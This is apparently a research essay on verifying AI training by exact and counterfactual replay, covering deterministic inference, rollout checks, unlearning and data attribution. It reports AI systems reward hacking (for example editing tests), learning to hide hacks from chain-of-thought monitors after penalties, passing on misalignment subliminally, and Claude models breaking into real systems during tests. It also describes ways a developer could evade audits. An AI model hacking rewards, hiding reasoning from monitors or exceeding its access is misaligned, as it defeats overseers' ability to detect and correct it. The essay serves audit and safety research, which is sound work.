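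These results suggest that regeneration takes a manageable amount of compute, although a match still requires the same model, software and type of GPU. *Detent* found that even in SGLang's deterministic mode, randomly sampled answers changed whenever another request in the batch used certain other sampling settings.

### When generation and training disagree

Developers have a reason besides audits to make rollouts exactly reproducible. The program that generates rollouts and the one that trains the model can otherwise round differently and give the same token different probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab found that this mismatch can make the reward fall sharply partway through a run. Training went smoothly when the two programs' probabilities matched bit for bit.

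Batch-invariant kernels alone don't guarantee this agreement, because the two programs often split the model differently. Generation software may use tensor parallelism, which divides each matrix among several GPUs, while the training program computes the whole product on one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this by always adding in the same tree:

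((a₁ + a₂) + (a₃ + a₄)) + ((a₅ + a₆) + (a₇ + a₈))

One GPU can compute all of this, two can each compute one half and then add the halves, or four can each start with one pair. The rounding is the same in every case because the brackets stay the same.

They tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With Qwen3-8B, they ran each problem from a mathematics competition under 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, using the same seed. Ordinary software gave 12 different answers per problem on average. Batch-invariant kernels alone lowered the average to 7.87, and adding the tree lowered it to 1. Together, the two methods made generation with Qwen3-8B take 22 to 63 percent longer.

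They then used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with generation running on four GPUs. The model solved 73 percent of problems on the first try with exact agreement, 68 percent with batch-invariant kernels alone, and 60 percent with ordinary software. vLLM (2025) demonstrated exact agreement on a model of the same size and reported more stable training.

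*Detent* achieved exact agreement in token probabilities on an 8-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, and generation took 1.03 times as long per token as normal. With ordinary software, only 1 to 48 percent of tokens had exactly matching probabilities. In another experiment, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a recipe known to be unstable, the average reward under ordinary software fell from 0.73 to 0.44 between steps 299 and 500. With exact agreement, the average reward was still rising and reached 0.84.

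These experiments are small. Thinking Machines Lab's run also went smoothly without exact agreement when the training program corrected for the mismatch by weighting each answer based on the two probabilities. A developer satisfied with that correction would have little reason of its own to seek exact agreement.

### Checking rollouts that nearly match

If the developer's software isn't exactly reproducible, an auditor can still test whether the model plausibly generated a rollout. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that was meant for customers of companies that run language models, but also suits stored rollouts.

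The test relies on how most generation software picks tokens at random. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. Suppose the scores for "Queens" and "New" are 5.0 and 4.2, and the noise is 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.1, so the software picks "Queens". A small rounding difference on the auditor's GPU wouldn't change the result. If the recorded token is "New" instead, the auditor notes a gap of 0.2, the difference between the totals. The gap is zero when the tokens match. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

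More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, even on different hardware. The test could reliably detect within 300 tokens that the model's weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Smaller deviations took thousands of tokens to detect. For one model, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the honest runs came from several types of GPU.

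An auditor needs the seed, because without it they can check only whether the model could plausibly have produced the text. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a test by adjusting the randomness of a compressed model until its average matched the original's, but their own test still detected the difference.

They also tested fingerprints of the model's internal values, which detected 4-bit compression with only two tokens. But fingerprints have a serious weakness in an audit of stored rollouts, because a developer can write any text, run the correct model over it and record a perfect fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

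The test with seeds would probably catch a long planted answer if the auditor looked at that answer separately, but an average over a large batch could hide it. Rollouts generated with the wrong seed stood out after 100 to 500 tokens, and text that somebody else wrote should fit the noise no better. A developer could also exploit near-ties between tokens. If either of two tokens would be legitimate at 2 percent of the positions in a 500-token answer, the developer could make 10 choices and so pick from about a thousand versions of the answer. Exact generation removes this freedom because every token has to match.

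For either kind of check, the auditor can give the model the complete rollout, including any tool replies, and compute the scores at every position at once instead of generating text token by token. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of this method at three to five times that of ordinary generation. The test is exact if the computation matches the original bit for bit. In *Detent*, recomputing all 512 rollouts in one pass gave exactly the original probabilities.

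An auditor could therefore replay the updates exactly from stored rollouts and use the seeds to check a random sample of the rollouts, which would take much less compute than regenerating them all. Sampling would still miss rare planted answers, for the same reason that random checks can miss a single poisoned step in pretraining.

### Other kinds of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning, another post-training method, is easier to replay because the model learns from a fixed set of example answers. For this method, Miles runs the same training program without generating anything. The auditor can confirm which examples the developer used, but not who or what wrote them.

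In on-policy distillation, a model writes answers and a second model, the teacher, scores their tokens. The record has to identify the teacher's exact weights, and the auditor needs access to those weights to check the scores. A developer might be reluctant to give access if the teacher is unreleased.

LoRA makes the record much smaller. For the 744-billion-parameter model in LMSYS's demonstration, the weights LoRA adds take up 212 megabytes. A developer would need 212 gigabytes to save them after each of 1,000 steps, plus a few times as much for the optimizer state. An auditor could then check any step without replaying the ones before it.

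### How much of a run anyone has replayed

LMSYS's September 2025 experiment is still the closest thing to an exact replay of a full reinforcement learning run. LMSYS trained Qwen3-8B twice with the same settings and got identical curves. At the time, the method didn't support mixture-of-experts models or models split across more than two GPUs. LMSYS was also repeating its own run, which is easier than reproducing someone else's from a record.

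By late 2026, the separate parts worked on larger models. *Detent* reproduced individual rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter model, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes batch-invariant kernels for a much larger one. DeepSeek wrote two attention kernels to keep the GPUs busy, one using a single processing unit per request and the other using several. Both add in the same order, so they give the same result. But in August 2026, Miles still offered exact agreement between generation and training only for the Qwen 3 family, and its large demonstration used a model outside that family.

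Nobody seems to have published an exact replay of a complete run on a frontier-scale model, with tools and late rollouts. *Detent* names training with tools as its next target. Such runs produce very long contexts, and only a few slow rollouts may remain near the end of a step, so the software has to split each sum among many processing units to stay fast. Batch-invariant kernels have had the most trouble staying fast under these conditions.

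## Which safety claims a replay can confirm

Suppose an auditor replays a model's entire training, from the random initial weights to the end of post-training, and every step matches the record bit for bit. Imagining this sets the technical difficulties aside and leaves the last premise of the case for replay, that what a replay confirms has some bearing on safety. These are seven claims a developer might make, and how far a perfect replay would support them:

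| Claim | Does it follow from a perfect replay? | What else the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These weights came from this record | Yes | Nothing |
| No undeclared data changed the weights | Yes | Nothing |
| The developer left out a class of dangerous data | No | A search of the data |
| The developer used a stated amount of compute | Only for the recorded steps | Evidence about the developer's other computing |
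| Nobody rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning | No | A reading of the grading code and of what the graders received |
| The developer applied safety training as described | Partly | A reading of the examples |
| The model will not deceive people or cause serious harm | No | Tests, monitoring, and an argument about situations nobody has tested |

### What follows directly

If the replayed weights are the same as the released ones, the recorded data, code, settings and seeds are enough to produce exactly this model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* points out that disclosure alone doesn't establish that. The top tier of the Model Openness Framework, which grades how open a model is, has 17 components, including the raw training data and intermediate checkpoints. Even if a developer published all 17, outsiders might still be unable to rebuild the same weights from them.

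The paper compares replay to reproducible builds, in which different people compile the same source code and check that they get the same program. Debian and other software projects work on this because published source code doesn't protect users if an attacker controls the server that compiles it. Replay offers similar protection against someone who tampers with a training run.

A matching replay also shows that no undeclared data changed the weights, though only for the stages the auditor replayed. If people use the model through a website, the auditor also has to check that the company is serving those weights, for example with the seed-based test in *DiFR*.

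### Claims that need someone to read the record

A replay confirms which dataset a developer used. If the developer says it left out all texts on writing software exploits, somebody still has to search the dataset for them, and reading a sample isn't enough. Open-1B's data came from 332 million documents. An auditor who read 3,000 of them at random and found no such texts could say with 95 percent confidence only that the collection has fewer than about 330,000.

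The auditor would need a program that scans everything, and the program would miss some exploit texts. If it catches 99 percent of them and the raw collection had 20,000, 200 get through. A dishonest developer could also encode the texts so that the program doesn't recognise them.

Filtering is an ordinary data-processing job, much like the word count, so the auditor can also re-run the developer's filter on the raw collection and check that it removes the same documents. Reading the documents the filter removed, and those it only just kept, is probably the quickest way to find out what the developer meant by "texts on writing software exploits".

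An auditor can calculate a training run's compute from its record. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Open-1B, with 1.61 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A replay confirms that the run contained those steps, which supports a claim that the developer used at least that much compute. But a developer trying to stay under a legal threshold has to show that its total was no higher than it declared. Suppose a rule applies above 10²⁵ operations and the developer declares a run of 8 × 10²⁴. If it used another 4 × 10²⁴ on a second model that wrote some of the training data, the total is over the threshold, but a replay of the declared run would still match. Failed runs and discarded rollouts leave no trace in the weights, so the replay wouldn't reveal them either. The auditor would need evidence about the rest of the developer's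 chips, such as the logged memory hashes described earlier.

Replay is more useful for claims about safety training, because it confirms the order of events as well as the data. Suppose a developer says it ended training with 50,000 examples of refusing dangerous requests. If its engineers then ran another 2,000 steps to make the model refuse less often, the replayed weights wouldn't match the final weights unless the record included those steps. The auditor still has to read the 50,000 examples to find out whether they teach what the developer says they teach.

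The auditor also has to replay the right stages. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, rather than from other stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, which warns that it may not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini. If it does apply more widely, that would help auditors, because supervised fine-tuning is much easier to replay than reinforcement learning.

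### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, often called a chain of thought (CoT), for signs of misbehaviour. One form of misbehaviour is reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the developer didn't intend. For instance, a coding model might edit the tests so that its broken program passes. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking by reading its reasoning, and that this can work far better than monitoring only the model's actions.

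If a developer penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward. An auditor might want to check whether they succeeded.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which this went wrong. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

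| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Frequency of words related to hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that hacking had more than halved. If hacks rose in line with the second measure, for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and silent hacks rose from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning again, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it is only one comparison.

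### What logs reveal and what replay adds

To check a developer's claim that graders did not see the model's reasoning, an auditor would start with the logs of what each grader received. If the reasoning appears in those logs, the claim is false and no replay is needed.

A replay can match the original training run even if that run contained an accidental mistake. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which counts at least one earlier incident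 at the company. A perfect replay of any of these runs would have matched the original because it would have repeated the faulty grading.

Logs are less helpful when they are incomplete, and a company can lose track of some of its logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real systems because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Only while assembling material for METR did it notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

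Replay reveals missing training logs, because the auditor can't reproduce the next checkpoint if a batch of rollouts is absent from the record. It wouldn't have revealed the missing test transcripts, because testing a model doesn't change its weights.

Replay also makes it harder to lie about what a grader saw. Suppose a model solves a coding problem twice with the same shortcut but mentions the shortcut in its reasoning only once. A grader that reads only the solutions misses the shortcut and scores both attempts 1. In the simplified GRPO from the previous section, both advantages are then zero and the weights don't change. A grader that also reads the reasoning scores the attempt that mentions the shortcut 0 and the other 1. The advantages are then −0.5 and 0.5, so the update makes the model less likely to mention shortcuts.

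Suppose the developer tries to hide that the grader read the reasoning by deleting the reasoning from the log of the grader's inputs. An auditor who re-runs the grader on that log gets scores of 1 and 1, but the recorded scores are 1 and 0. If the developer changes the recorded scores to 1 and 1, the replayed update is zero and the weights no longer match. To avoid both mismatches, the developer would have to write a different grader that produces the original scores without reading the reasoning, and an auditor who reads the grading code would have to accept it.

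This check won't reveal that a grader saw the reasoning if seeing it never changed a score, but in that case seeing it didn't change the weights either. The check requires a grader that always gives the same input the same score, so it doesn't work for human raters.

An auditor who confirms that nobody graded the reasoning still doesn't know whether it reliably reflects what the model is doing. In toy experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a model penalised for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers also train models on the outputs of earlier models, which may pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading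 at OpenAI.

The same review describes a problem that OpenAI's evidence couldn't rule out. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. Suppose that in 0.1 percent of those, the reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power, and the grader lowered the score each time. That is 15 in every million training episodes (the review's figure is ten times too high), but the run was so large that this might have been enough to teach the model to leave such goals out of its reasoning. OpenAI's general measure of how well the reasoning can be monitored might not have changed. Redwood Research estimated a chance of about 3 percent that the grading had suppressed mentions of this or something similarly worrying.

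According to the review, OpenAI's post is reasonable overall but "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that the company reports selectively. A matching replay that regenerated the rollouts would show this reader that OpenAI hadn't removed the embarrassing ones. The stored rollouts would also contain the model's reasoning from before it learned to leave anything out, so the auditor could search them for mentions of gaining power. If there were none, the model might still have had that goal and never written it down.

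### A replay repeats hidden flaws

Replay is limited as a safety check because it reproduces a flaw as faithfully as everything else. Gensyn's faulty attention code would have passed a replay, though an expert could have found the mistake by reading the code. An expert would miss some other flaws even after reading every line of code and every training example.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they fine-tuned another copy of the same original model, the student, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning.

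They repeated this with a teacher that gave harmful answers on many topics after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of a normal teacher.

A model with two weights shows how training on numbers can pass on a preference. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the teacher and student both start with weights of 1. The input is (0, 1) for the owl question, so its answer depends only on w₂, and (1, 1) for the number task. The teacher's weights have moved to 1.2 and 1.4, so it outputs 2.6 on the number task, and the student outputs 2. The student then takes one training step toward the teacher's 2.6, with a squared loss and a learning rate of 0.25, which moves both of its weights to 1.3. Its answer to the owl question rises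 from 1 to 1.3, most of the way to the teacher's 1.4, although it never trained on that question.

Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, a small enough step of imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student started from different models.

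The later paper *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced the effect to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect, which gives developers an easy defence. The finding is less helpful to an auditor, who has to suspect a particular preference already and can find those tokens only by comparing several teachers.

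If a developer fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers generated by a harmful teacher model, every claim in the table except the last could be true. The auditor would find no dangerous texts and the replay would match bit for bit, but the model would still give harmful answers.

Supporters of replay can reasonably answer that once the auditor has replayed everything, any strange behaviour in the model must come from something in the record. This rules out undeclared documents, hand-edited weights and many other explanations, including most kinds of sabotage. The record also helps auditors choose what to test, as Choi and colleagues argue. In the case of the number lists, an auditor who knew that another model had written them could test that teacher model for harmful behaviour and ask for its training record. A record that mentions only a file of numbers would be useless here, so developers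 should record how they made their data as well as how they used it.

A verified record could also support more systematic searches. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements are only as reliable as the rollouts and scores they use, and replay can check both.

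This answer seems right about sabotage but much weaker about traits that nobody intended. It helps only a little to know that the cause is somewhere in the record if the record contains trillions of tokens. Testers also have to notice a trait before they can look for its source. (Once they suspect a particular dataset, they can re-run the training without it.)

Even a perfect replay can't confirm that a model won't deceive people or cause serious harm. It only reproduces weights the auditor already has, so testing the copy can't reveal any behaviour that testing the original wouldn't. Knowing how the developer trained the model isn't enough either. Chang and colleagues found that hardware noise alone can change which prompts a model refuses, so nobody can work out a model's refusals from its training data.

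### What METR's reviewers lacked

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report helps show how much replay would add to a real audit. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

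| Gap in the evidence | Would replay close it? |
| --- | --- |
| The reviewers had only Anthropic's written account | For statements about training, yes |
| The evidence couldn't confidently rule out misalignment | No, though it would make the part about training more reliable |
| The methods might not have detected a higher risk | No, this needs better tests |
| Anthropic's monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested | No, because monitoring a model in use leaves no trace in its weights |

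Replay would probably not have changed the overall conclusion, which rested on what the models could do. This may change as later models become more capable, because reviewers will have to rely more on evidence about safeguards and training, and will have more reason to check it.

Other kinds of access can matter more than a replay. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even a full replay of training would not have shown how much AI was speeding up AI research, which was the question under review.

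Replay would help confirm some of the misalignment claims in Anthropic's risk report much more than others. It would do little to confirm the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, or the claims about monitoring. One argument in the report draws on Anthropic's experience with deliberately adversarial training processes. Those were separate experiments, so an auditor would need the records from them too.

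Replay would help most with the claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. A full replay would expose an undeclared update that an employee made to give a model a secret loyalty, but not documents the employee planted in the declared training data for the same purpose.

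## What an auditor learns by changing one thing and replaying

In counterfactual replay, an auditor changes one thing in the record of a training run, replays the run to produce a different model, and compares that model with the original. The comparison can show why the original behaves as it does, whereas an unchanged replay gives the auditor a copy of weights they already had. Counterfactual replay is the training version of exclusive replay, which data systems use to re-run a job without its bad inputs.

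Suppose a model gives harmful answers, and the auditor suspects a file of number lists in its fine-tuning data. The auditor returns to the last checkpoint before training used the file, removes the file, re-runs the rest of the training as recorded, and asks the original and retrained models the same test questions. The auditor could test a change to a reward or a setting in the same way.

Exact replay makes this comparison cleaner because the auditor can first repeat the stretch with nothing changed. If the weights match bit for bit, any difference in the altered run must come from the alteration. Without exact replay, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) got varying results in *Rewriting History* when they repeated part of a language model's pretraining from the same checkpoint with the same data. They attributed this to the way training is distributed across GPUs, and ran every version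 of their experiments three to five times.

### Why one altered re-run isn't enough

Even with exact replay, an auditor still needs repeats. Removing even one harmless example slightly changes the next update, and small differences can grow over the following steps. The altered run therefore ends at different weights both because the model didn't learn from the missing data and because its training took a different numerical path. The change in path alone can raise or lower the model's misbehaviour rate.

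Here is an example with invented numbers. The original model misbehaves on 4 percent of test questions, and a model re-trained without the suspect file misbehaves on 2 percent. Runs that differ only in trivial ways have a spread (standard deviation) of 1.5 percentage points. If the auditor averages n runs on each side, the difference between the averages has a spread of

1.5 · √(2/n)

| Runs on each side | Spread of the difference | Chance of a gap of 2 points or more if the file has no effect |
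| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1 points | 35% |
| 3 | 1.2 points | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 3.5% |
| 9 | 0.7 points | 0.5% |

With one run on each side, a harmless file would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. If the file does add 2 points, the auditor needs about nine runs on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent threshold. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many runs.

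Repeating the unmodified run exactly would give 4 percent every time, which makes the spread look like zero. To measure the real spread, the auditor has to deliberately vary something, such as the order of the data after the checkpoint. Another good control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen examples instead of the suspect ones.

A single exact re-run shows that this particular run, without the file, would have produced a model that misbehaves on 2 percent of the questions. But removing an unrelated file, such as one of recipes, might have had the same result. The re-run therefore doesn't show what the original file usually does, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to use it again.

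The spread can be large for real safety measures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning several models five times each with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

Asking each model more questions doesn't solve this problem, though it does help with a separate one, that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Chang and colleagues cite a finding that this randomness changes a model's decision to refuse or comply on about a quarter of prompts, on average. But the error bars that researchers usually report cover only the uncertainty in testing one model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that re-running one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds produced variation between runs about twice as large as that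 uncertainty.

### Loss spikes

In the best-known early use of this method, Google's engineers tested whether bad data caused sudden jumps in training loss, a question unrelated to safety. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the loss jumped on roughly 20 occasions while they were training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022.

*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) describes how one team handled loss spikes during training. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike didn't come back. When they later fed the skipped batches to the model at a different point in training, there was no spike either, so the data alone didn't cause the spikes. The cause was probably the combination of particular batches with the state the model was in.

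*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, describes a similar case in a model with 375 billion parameters. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 ten times. Six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed those steps without a spike.

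If nothing else changed, the deeper rollback probably worked because rounding differences had 3,500 steps to grow, so the model reached the same batches with slightly different weights. On fully deterministic hardware, it would have reached them with the same weights and spiked again. The extra steps covered about 120 billion tokens, or 0.8 percent of pretraining. The run later spiked again around step 200,520, so persistently that the training system resumed it more than forty times from one checkpoint before another, deeper rollback got it past the spikes.

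Experiments on smaller models support the view that the state matters as well as the data. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they skipped the batches that triggered a sudden spike and restored the earlier optimizer state, they only postponed the next spike. They also compared five pairs of runs. The runs in each pair shared a seed and differed only in whether the normalisation layers had adjustable weights, and those with adjustable weights had far fewer spikes.

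Loss spikes are easy to study this way because a jump from 0.9 to 18 is obvious without statistics. A change in how often a model lies would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Deleting data by replaying without them

European law gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their personal data erased, but a model may have already trained on the data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tests the most literal solution, which is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on the data and replay the training without them.

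The method replaces each deleted example with a blank that contributes nothing to the loss. Every other example stays in its original batch, with the same seed and learning rate. The program sums the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because with averaging, removing one example would give the others more weight.

Abdullah X first replayed three training runs with nothing deleted, on models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and got identical weights and optimizer states. He then deleted a random 5 percent of the largest model's training examples and replayed its run. All 2.8 billion weights matched those from a separate run with the same deletion. Both runs used largely the same code, so a bug could have affected both. Each run used only one GPU, which avoids the problem of adding up gradients across a cluster.

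These runs continued the training of existing models for a short time, so they were cheap. The largest took 53 minutes. But the replay without the deleted examples took 52, because the first of them came up almost at the beginning. If m deleted examples are scattered at random through a run, the share of the run that has to be repeated is on average about

m / (m + 1)

even with a checkpoint at every step. One example means repeating half the run, and 20 examples mean repeating 95 percent. Deletion is cheaper when the examples sit together near the end. For the smallest model, removing 203 late examples meant repeating 41 percent of the steps.

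The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls exact deletion computationally infeasible for large language models. This seems right for documents scattered through pretraining, but too sweeping for data from a short final fine-tuning stage.

The experiments also show that removing the same data in different ways can produce different models. Abdullah X compared leaving blanks with two other methods: shortening the affected batches, and repacking the remaining examples into full ones. Both gave different weights from the run with blanks, although none of the three runs used the deleted examples. An auditor checking a developer's claim to have deleted data would therefore need to know which method the developer used.

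Exact deletion may not change behaviour much either. Abdullah X fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, then replayed the training without 400 of them. The two models scored almost the same on a standard test of the deleted material. He draws no conclusion because he hadn't measured how much the model knew before the fine-tuning.

### Tracing a behaviour to its data

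Auditors usually start with a behaviour without knowing which data caused it. Re-training once for every suspect example would take far too long, so researchers first estimate each example's influence and then re-train to check the estimates.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful material starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to a set of general questions were then misaligned.

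One influence score compares two gradients. The first gives the direction the weights would have to move to make harmful answers more likely, and the second gives the direction a training example pushes them. The example scores 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A more elaborate score that also estimates the curvature of the loss worked slightly better.

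They then removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned again, 12 times for each version, using four sets of starting values and three data orders:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | About 45% |
| A random fifth | Almost unchanged |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The random removal is the important control because it shows that the other changes didn't come from having less data. Removing the fifth of the data that a standard safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so an auditor who picked out the worst-looking examples would probably have blamed the wrong ones.

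Even the best-chosen fifth accounted for only 5 of the 45 points. The causes overlapped so much that a random 5 percent of the examples, about 300, made the model at least as misaligned as the full set did. Such overlap is a serious problem for counterfactual replay, because if several files each teach the same bad behaviour, removing any one of them may change nothing, and an auditor could wrongly clear them all. Training on each suspect file alone, as well as on everything except that file, would help catch this.

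Nadkarni and colleagues applied the same idea to pretraining. They took early checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model, edited the documents that came next, and re-ran 500 steps of the smaller version or 150 of the larger. To stop the model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced documents that mentioned both Paris and France. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above what the model would have got by always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed the learning completely, but required changing 17 to 44 percent of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

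The repeated runs show which results to trust. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 89.8 percent after re-training on the original documents, with a spread of 0.8 points over three runs. Replacing the documents that a keyword search had matched to the questions lowered the score to 76.0 percent, with a spread of 0.6, a clear drop. When a different search method chose the documents, the score was 86.0 percent with a spread of 2.8, and three runs aren't enough to rule out chance for a drop of that size.

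They also reduced gender bias by swapping pronouns in documents about stereotyped professions, which is closer to what a safety auditor would test. However, they measured every effect right after the edited stretch. Finding out whether an effect lasts until the end of training would require re-running all the training after that stretch.

### Changing a reward

Counterfactual replay could also help measure the effects of mistakes in reinforcement learning. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its accidental grading of written reasoning had effects that are hard to measure. An auditor could return to the last checkpoint before the mistake, hide the reasoning from the grader, rerun the training, and compare how often the original and replayed models take a shortcut without mentioning it in their reasoning.

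This takes more work than removing fine-tuning examples. After the first changed update, the model differs from the one that wrote the stored rollouts, so the auditor has to generate and grade new ones and get new replies from any tools. The effect may also be too small to detect without many runs, since the faulty grader scored only a small share of the training episodes.

### Which stages are cheap enough to re-run

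An altered run has to continue from the change to the end of training, so testing a late change takes much less compute than testing an early one. The 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, for instance, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, 1.9 trillion in a middle stage with longer texts, and about 0.33 trillion in its final supervised fine-tuning. The table leaves out the model's reinforcement learning and assumes nine re-runs on each side, as in the invented example.

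| Where the change comes | Tokens in each re-run | All 18 re-runs, compared with the original training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of pretraining | 17.3 trillion | 18 times |
| Halfway through pretraining | 9.8 trillion | 10 times |
| Start of the middle stage | 2.2 trillion | 2.3 times |
| Start of the final fine-tuning | 0.33 trillion | 0.3 times |

No auditor could afford the first two rows for a frontier model. Even the last row would be a big project, because the final fine-tuning took 8.6 days. Short fine-tuning runs are easier to repeat. Paulo and colleagues used runs of fewer than 400 steps, so they could do 12 for every version.

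For early changes, an auditor might experiment on a smaller model instead. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that training data affects small and large models in similar ways. Developers already choose training data for large models by testing it on small ones. The K2-Horizon models also give some support to the paper's claim. Four of them, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and their loss curves had nearly the same shape.

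But similar loss curves don't guarantee similar behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter model was so unstable that the team rolled it back 43 times, compared with once for the 3.7-billion-parameter model. Paulo and colleagues found that the examples that most influenced misalignment differed between model sizes and families. Influence scores from one model still helped choose examples for another, but they worked best on the model that produced them. A small stand-in would probably also miss subliminal learning, because it doesn't start from the same weights as the teacher.

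Small models therefore seem good enough for narrowing down a list of suspect datasets. An auditor who wants to attribute a model's behaviour to one dataset should still confirm the link on that model, at least when the data came late enough in training for a replay to be practical.

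## Who could carry out a replay and how secrets would be kept

An auditor needs the weights, training data, code and suitable GPUs to replay a run, whether exactly or with a suspect file left out. These include a developer's most valuable secrets. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for AI law from June 2026, warns that weights and training infrastructure attract attackers, including "well-resourced state actors". If a developer gives copies to an auditor, attackers can try to steal them from the auditor too.

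The four main ways to arrange a replay, or replace it with something equivalent, differ mainly in whom each side has to trust. The developer can give an auditor full access. Isolated machines in the developer's building can do the replay and release only the answer. The developer can train on hardware that signs a statement of what it ran. Or the developer can produce a mathematical proof that reveals almost nothing beyond what it proves.

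### An auditor with full access

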